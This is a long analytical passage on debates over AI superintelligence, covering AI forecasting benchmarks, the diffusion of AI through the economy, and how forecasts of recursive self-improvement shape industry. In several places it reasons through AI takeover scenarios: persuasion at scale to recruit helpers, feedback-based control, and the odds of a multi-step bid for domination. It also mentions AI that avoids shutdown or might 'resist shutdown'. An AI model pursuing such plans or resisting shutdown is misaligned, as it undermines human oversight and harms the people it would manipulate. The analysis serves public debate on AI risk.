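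Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. His slides for *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster machine wins easily. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance and which no forecaster or persuader can remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

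Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the savannah had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they mean people with modern training and tools, not human biology. The irreducible error can also fall, for instance when polling improves. This is a fair answer, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because if AI improves forecasting and people adopt its methods, human forecasters improve too.

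### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems on questions about the future. In an earlier analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute estimated that superforecasters led by about one year of AI progress and expected the gap to close around November 2026.

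The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner than expected. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

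Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a newspaper column, gives the scores from around September:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| General public | 62.8 |
| Ordinary language models | just over 61 |

A ForecastBench score of 50 matches always guessing even odds, and 100 is perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest.

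Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human scores date from 2024 and come from individuals working mostly alone, although teams forecast better. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. When GPT-4.5, an older model, was given the market price for each question, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. The company has a financial interest in the answer, but its first objection is strong because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is specifically about teams.

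Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the second objection. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the market prices it was shown. The 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the result is not evidence that people have better judgement than AI. The result may mean that market prices already reflect most of what anyone can know, which would support the idea that irreducible error is high.

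In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander considers whether AI could forecast much better than the best people. A 2010 study found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film revenues. Alexander answers that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters have beaten a simple baseline by three times as much as the markets did in sport. He puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70%.

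Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction now looks weaker than the prediction itself. They think forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a machine's speed gives it no decisive advantage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen disagrees, calling speed and capacity AI's main advantage. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because they lack time for the full analysis.

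Matching individual forecasters does not amount to a meaningful lead over teams, so the prediction has held so far. If AI scores level off just above the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026, which should at least replace the two-year-old baseline.

Good scores on ordinary forecasting questions also do not show that an AI could control events, which requires predicting the effects of its actions. A forecaster who sees people carrying umbrellas can predict rain, but handing out umbrellas will not cause it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions that begin with a condition. Experts interviewed for that November essay expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind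 the best superforecasters on such questions.

### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to judge, because changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting them to do something that harms them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others asked people to bear a small cost, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do voluntarily. An AI could do very well on such tests and still be unable to talk a guard into opening a vault.

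Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. This modestly supports their view, though campaigns may not have used the best systems, or may have used them poorly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison also leaves out scale. An AI no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster could hold a million conversations at once, and if one person in ten thousand did what it asked, it would have a hundred helpers. A fraudster having a few conversations a day would need centuries to reach as many people. An AI could therefore gain power through persuasion even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how well it performs in any single conversation.

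Chaos in the brain offers little protection against this strategy, since the AI would not need to predict what any particular person would do. But chaos might make it harder to control one chosen person for long. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that if a manipulator has to keep intervening, a few days away from it could be enough to free the victim from its influence.

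### Arguments that machines can never match people

AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can build a machine with human intelligence. As *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* summarises their reasoning, human intelligence is a complex system, and nobody has the mathematics to model complex systems in general. They add that AI can only reproduce what it has already seen.

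A reader commenting under the summary makes the argument more carefully. The reader argues that a neural network works only if its training data represents the situations it will meet. Human behaviour keeps producing new situations, so no data set can represent it, and a trained network can never fully emulate a person.

AI's later successes have refuted the claim that it can only reproduce existing material. Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, whose solutions nobody had written down. These successes also weaken the argument that AI cannot match people because it cannot emulate them. The best systems forecast as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, whose questions concern events that had not happened when the models were trained, in societies that keep changing.

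Complex systems probably keep changing in ways that past data cannot capture, which limits long-range plans. But human planners also learn from the past, so this gives them no obvious advantage over a machine.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology that today's algorithmic approach cannot produce true general intelligence. They hold that an algorithm can only work with possibilities somebody has defined for it, whereas living things notice new ones that serve their goals. A screwdriver, for example, can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

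Language models have weakened the argument that no algorithm can find all the uses of an object because nobody can list them. These models can suggest unusual uses for a screwdriver, although nobody gave them a list, and they find new methods in mathematics. These successes do not show that a program can have its own goals as an organism does, because people mostly still choose the goals. However, a system could be very powerful while pursuing goals someone else gave it.

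Kauffman's point that nobody can list future possibilities applies to humans as well as to a superintelligence. A superintelligence in 1900 could not have predicted the modern economy, but it might have adapted to each new invention faster than anyone else.

### Steering without long forecasts

The best reply to the argument from chaos is that control does not require predicting far ahead. Heninger and Johnson's investigation uses the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path after about 12 bounces. Good players keep control without such predictions by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoiding the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. A comment quoted under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

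Feedback makes this possible. In the temperature example, an error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every day ruins a forecast after five days. But if a controller could measure the temperature once a day and bring it back to within 0.1 degrees of the target, the error would never exceed 0.2 degrees. The controller could do this for years without forecasting more than a day ahead.

Another commenter on the same essay argues that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can partly replace one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but quite simple controllers can hold it because they react quickly.

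This refutes the claim that an unpredictable system must be uncontrollable. It also shows that a controller needs frequent measurements, a way to act, and enough speed to correct an error before it grows too large. An AI could have all three inside a computer network. It would have much less control over a war or a national economy, where reliable information may arrive weeks late and many actions cannot be undone.

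Unlike plasma, people can counteract attempts to predict or control them. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that rivals with tighter feedback loops can cancel out a small intervention, even if they are less intelligent. They can also make themselves hard to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. If an AI quietly tried to move a market, for example, traders who watch prices all day would profit from correcting the distortions.

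Defenders of the superintelligence scenario answer that an AI only has to outperform people, not overcome physical limits. A small advantage can be enough if the AI can use it many times. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 90% chance of being ahead after a thousand independent bets of the same size. AI systems can already act on very many small opportunities in markets and computer networks.

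A bid for world domination may require many steps to succeed in a row, unlike a long series of small bets, where some can fail. If it depended on 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 12% of the time. An AI that could repair half of its failures would raise this to about 36%. It could do better by choosing plans with fewer risky steps or waiting for a better opportunity, but a failure that people noticed might lead them to shut it down.

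The size of an AI's advantage depends on its rivals. Against people without AI, it would be far faster and could attend to far more things at once. It might have no advantage over opponents who had AI of similar quality and had kept control of the networks, factories and weapons it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to the second situation. A fast takeoff would make that situation less likely, because one system could pull far ahead before anyone else had a comparable AI to use against it.

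## From capability to social change

Even a very capable AI has little effect on society if it stays in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor built a model of technological change around this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its capabilities grow very fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

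"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will spread in much the same way as those of earlier general-purpose technologies. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since the paper also calls electricity and the internet normal.

### Four stages with separate speed limits

The model divides technological change into four stages. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example, a measure and a speed limit for each.

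| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Capable models may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

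A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is a product, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. A model that passes the bar exam is still at the invention stage, because lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because each round of improvement needed data from real roads, and safety limited how quickly developers could collect it.

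A company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on what people then do with the product. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their essay puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI raises output by 25% during the hours people use it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

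### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Electricity is the main historical precedent for slow change. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network account of the economic historian Paul David's work.

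David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and it took about two more decades for them to provide half. By 1930 electricity supplied 80% of manufacturing power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). Manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

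The delay came from the design of the factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Replacing only the engine with one large electric motor brought modest savings. Small steam engines were very inefficient, but small electric motors worked well, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains. Each machine could therefore have its own motor, and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and capital. To get that extra output, owners needed new buildings and routines, and those with steam-powered factories that still worked well had little reason to hurry.

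David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that electricity was not the only cause of the boom. Wages had risen steeply after mass immigration ended, which gave American owners a strong reason to reorganise. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good analogy for AI, but he gives equal weight to the boom that followed the spread of information technology in the 1990s, and that boom faded disappointingly early. A long delay therefore doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

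Other technologies have also spread slowly. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. They also found that newer technologies spread faster, so an average that includes steamships is a poor forecast for software. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between early access and deep use.

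### Lagging parts and old machines

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology develops by its own logic and society can only adjust to it. Scholars in science and technology studies have long argued that people shape a technology through what they buy, forbid and reorganise, so its effects cannot be inferred from its design.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, provided some evidence for this in a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record suggests only that social effects are hard to predict, and they could come faster than expected as easily as slower.

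The historian Thomas Hughes offers a more specific reason for delay. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he treats electricity as a large technical system that included banks, regulators and engineering schools as well as generators and wires. Such a system advances unevenly, and Hughes used a military term, "reverse salient", for a part that falls behind. Edison's direct current, for example, was economical only over short distances, which held back the whole system until engineers turned to alternating current.

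The reorganisation of work may be lagging behind the rest of the AI system. A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that spending on AI hardware is growing faster than spending on computers and communications did at the same stage in the 1990s, while investment in reorganising work seems to be growing more slowly. In the 1990s, the industries that eventually gained most were those that redesigned their work the most, rather than those that bought the most hardware. Official statistics may miss some of the reorganisation, since an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on intangibles in 2026.

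However, in Hughes's theory, engineers and investors concentrate on the lagging parts because solutions there pay best, so those parts may catch up. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their work.

David Edgerton, another historian, argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people actually use. The German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks but depended heavily on horses. Air traffic control, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Edgerton also compares each technology with the available alternatives. By that standard, using a chatbot to answer a question that a search engine would have answered almost as well changes very little, even though the chatbot gains a user.

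The continued use of old technology doesn't protect people from the effects of new technology. Tanks decided battles while armies still used horses, and a few organisations could gain enormous power even if most offices worked as before.

### The long Industrial Revolution

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that the Singularity began with the Industrial Revolution, because that was when people lost the ability to foresee how they would soon be living, and when vast systems that no individual understood began to organise their lives. Besides steam and electricity, these changes involved bureaucracies that coordinated thousands of workers, markets that linked strangers across continents, and schools and newspapers that created national publics. They call the whole process the Long Industrial Revolution and consider AI its latest stage.

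Researchers should therefore study how AI combines with existing institutions. Suppose a welfare office uses a language model to summarise each claim. The office already simplifies people's circumstances to fit a form, and the model simplifies them further. Some claimants may do better because the summary includes details that no box on the form covers, while others may lose because their circumstances are rare in the model's training data. The harm depends partly on whether claimants can see the summary and appeal against it, which the office and the courts decide.

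Another consequence is that people will have to respond politically, as they did in earlier stages. Farrell sets this view beside *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter). The view is less useful for judging how fast change will happen. The Industrial Revolution took generations, but it was very fast compared with anything before it, and the next stage could be faster still. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now" (Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). They warn that the transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much more rapid (CMS, 2026, *‘We Must Act Now’*). The statement offers no new evidence, but it shows that an economist can know the economic history without expecting slow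 change.

### Testing the model on 2026

AI has gained users very quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, the figure was 62% in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies.

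Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons because personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, answers that AI should be compared with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to spread. It adds that surveys of adults miss AI that companies build into their own software. Both objections are reasonable, and counting users cannot resolve them. Economic statistics can mislead too, because GDP largely leaves out the value consumers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimates that for generative AI this value is $172 billion a year in the United States.

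Software is the hardest case for the four-stage model. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of social media feeds, which run on increasingly general AI models but still needed perhaps a million lines of other code written by people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this point is already outdated, since some companies now write very little code by hand and Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. At these companies the change took a year or two.

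The gains were smaller than the change in how people work. Anthropic's staff add eight times as much code a day as they used to, but Kwa estimated that their effective output had only somewhat more than doubled. People still have to decide what to build and check that it works. The four-stage model correctly predicts this gap but is wrong about the speed of change, at least for firms with expert users and few regulators.

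The same could happen in science. If AI helps a laboratory come up with thirty hypotheses a month but the laboratory can still test only ten, its backlog grows by twenty a month, and testing becomes what Hughes would call the reverse salient.

National employment figures fit the slow model well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) pointed out in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000 since October, according to HRD America.

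Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. Some occupations have fared worse. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth.

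These totals cannot show how many jobs AI has replaced, because the AI boom also creates work. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than if the earlier trend had continued. If AI began to replace workers faster just as the building boom ended, unemployment could rise quickly after years of reassuring figures.

### "Profoundly abnormal" technology

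In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. Such a tool needs a contract, a budget and staff training, but individual doctors started asking ChatGPT on their own, and one study found that 76% of them used it in clinical decisions.

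The American Medical Association's survey gives a very different impression. In 2024 about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Many more used AI for tasks such as transcribing notes. The questions in the two surveys were different, and neither survey shows how often AI changed a treatment. But Alexander and his co-authors are right that people can adopt a chatbot without waiting for their institution, which was never possible with a factory's power supply.

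They also argue that AI is unusually easy to fit into existing work because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it much like a paralegal. This challenges the analogy with electricity, since people had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a capable AI could itself read a company's procedures, ask staff about exceptions and draft a new way of working.

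Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better capabilities cannot remove the barriers to diffusion, many of which are coordination problems. Air traffic control, for example, is out of date even though it is widely known how costly that is. AI could help draft new regulations, but legislators would still have to agree to them.

Competition could get around some of these barriers. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from rivals that cannot change. This works in software or advertising but much less well for hospitals and courts, which people cannot easily leave. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. It mainly objects that the slowness of institutions is a feature of the institutions themselves, not evidence about whether AI is a normal technology.

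### Power without broad adoption

A fast takeoff could happen without hospitals or law firms adopting AI. In the scenario Alexander and his co-authors expect, the AI companies, the government and the military matter most. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and start using new ones immediately. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, and in one survey 51% of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week.

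The case for slow change has a serious gap. The four-stage model describes how a technology transforms a whole economy, but a small group with a powerful enough system might seize control before the economy had changed much. An AI company would still need time to acquire weapons, factories or the cooperation of people who have them, but a government already has all three.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can use AI without waiting for broad adoption or slow organisational change. They say their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Programs that find software flaws automatically have been "superhuman" for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who had the same tools and better access to their own systems. A biological attack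 would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and prefer it to restricting AI models, because rivals can match the best models within months.

But resilience also depends on diffusion. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported a review of the flaws found through Glasswing, Anthropic's project for defending important software with AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids lack adequate defences and that the American government has been slow to help. If they are right that institutions adapt slowly,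 that is a reason to worry more about attacks.

### Common ground

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people. They also agree that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years.

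Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. *AI 2027* predicts that it will follow once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, so slow diffusion would limit AI's capability as well as its effects. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

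The two camps already support several of the same policies. They want independent audits and whistleblower protections, and they oppose giving today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

The two camps' shared forecasts have had mixed success. They thought that, before strong AGI, AI would not work by itself for long periods, and that even in early 2029 it would probably be unable to discover new science independently. By May 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues accepted that agents could work almost unaided on some tasks for very long periods, even as they criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. AI has also solved major open problems in mathematics, which comes close to contradicting the forecast about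 science. Both camps also expected that people would still be doing most jobs in 2029, as they were in December 2026.

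## How forecasts of superintelligence shape what gets built

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast that AI will soon improve itself can affect what it predicts, because investors, engineers and governments act on it. Scholars in science and technology studies call research on such effects the sociology of expectations. This research raises the possibility that a takeoff becomes more likely, or at least starts sooner, because influential people expect one.

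### From promise to requirement

In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, described how promises about a technology shape what gets built. Engineers promise that a technology will do something valuable, and the promise brings them money and allies. Once enough people accept the promise, it becomes a requirement that the engineers have to meet, and rival firms and governments feel they have to keep up. In a 1998 article, van Lente and Rip traced this process in membrane technology. Researchers working on different kinds of filter had little to do with one another until some of them began to promote "membrane technology" as one promising field. The label attracted government money, and a real field grew up around it.

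Mads Borup and three colleagues reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). Promises can distort a technology as well as advance it. Modest promises attract less money, so early promises tend to be too high, and the disappointment that follows can damage a field that was making reasonable progress. People at some distance from the laboratory, such as investors, are often more confident than the researchers, who see the problems directly. AI fits this pattern only partly, because some of the boldest forecasts come from people who build the models.

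### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. The American chip industry turned this trend into a timetable in the early 1990s. Its roadmap set out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by what year, for the doubling to continue. The roadmap became international at the end of the decade.

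A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments at the same time, and different companies make them. A supplier whose product is ready two years early or two years late has no customers for it. Suppose ten suppliers all have to invest. If each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten invest is about 35%. If a trusted timetable raises each supplier's probability to 99%, the chance that all ten invest rises to about 90%.

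Firms then tried to get ahead of the timetable. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the date for chips with 180-nanometre features, and the 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecast helps explain why companies kept paying for the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

Believing a forecast could not remove physical limits, however. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but the chips ran too hot and the company abandoned the design before it reached 4 gigahertz. The industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016, when only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

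### Shared visions and their critics

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of a good society that people expect science and technology to bring about, and that institutions act on. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw their role as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. An imaginary therefore includes a view of who should be in charge and what their role is.

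Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* offers such a picture. Its timeline starts in 2021, when people wrote all the code, and continues through chatbots, coding agents and autonomous agents to a final stage, "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?". Placing a future event after a series of past ones makes it look like the next step in a fixed sequence. The essay says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable and that the outcome depends partly on people's choices. But it considers a stall unlikely and warns that faster progress would leave governments and societies little time to adapt. This picture, in which companies build AI and everyone else adjusts to it, is close to technological determinism.

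Critics can spread such a picture too. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about the power of its product but turns the promises into threats. The Associated Press's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) may contain an example. In it, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". His evidence that it is getting close comes from Anthropic's own charts, so his condemnation also advertises them. But if the charts are right, alarm is reasonable. Vinsel's term describes what a criticism does for a company, so readers still have to check whether the company's claim is true.

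### Where the belief came from

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker traces the expectation of superintelligence to science fiction, transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans through technology) and online rationalist circles. He thinks the idea appeals to technology billionaires because it reduces every problem to a technical one, justifies endless growth and promises escape from human limits, including death.

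In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven overlapping movements. The title's acronym stands for these movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. One link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds, independently of this history, that nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, so they want developers to build tools with a defined purpose.

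James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend transhumanism, had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it treats groups that disagree about politics and risk as a single movement and overlooks transhumanism's left-wing tradition. Yudkowsky had made a related complaint in 2007, that people use "Singularity" for three different ideas: steadily accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and an intelligence explosion. He is also hard to describe as a promoter of AI, since he called in TIME in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

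Warnings about superintelligence can attract people who want to build it. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Altman later wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. *Recursive Power* (2023) uses Musk's funding of OpenAI as an example of how longtermism guides venture capital.

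This history fits the sociology of expectations better than the charge that the forecast was salesmanship. Many of these people seem to have believed the forecast, and that belief led some of them to build the technology that others wanted to stop.

### Recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's share offering

By 2023, the expectation that a lead in AI would reinforce itself had appeared in a pitch to investors. According to a document that TechCrunch obtained that year, Anthropic told them that companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

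Three years later the company made the idea public as it prepared to sell shares. In May 2026 co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later Clark and Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, and the company urged an industrywide pause in AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's view that it was best to "socialize the concept".

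Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of the prospectus, followed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic predicts that AI will transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic also cites an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031, and says this is probably too low. In an amended filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

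In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets closing the loop as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If his reading is correct, a possibility that researchers once warned about has become a requirement in van Lente and Rip's sense.

The company has also made commitments that it needs rapid growth to pay for. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it cannot cancel. That is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, so it could hardly cover these payments and its other costs if growth stopped.

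In *RSI Is the New AGI*, the business scholar Ethan Mollick sees some marketing in Anthropic's framing, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The timing of the essay invites suspicion, but calling for a pause seems unlikely to help sell shares. Saini and Wang note that the prospectus also warns that the company's models might "resist shutdown". Companies have commercial reasons to promise growth and legal reasons to disclose dangers, so neither part of a prospectus is neutral. Saini and Wang's report also shows how hard it is for a developer to stop racing its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities, and the company then released Opus 5.5 as it sought to keep pace with OpenAI.

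OpenAI has something closer to a roadmap. In October 2025, Altman set the 2028 target for an automated researcher and a target of September 2026 for an AI "research intern". OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built the intern, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI both defined the intern and judged that it had met the target, whereas outsiders could measure the features of a 180-nanometre chip with a microscope.

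### What the "self" includes

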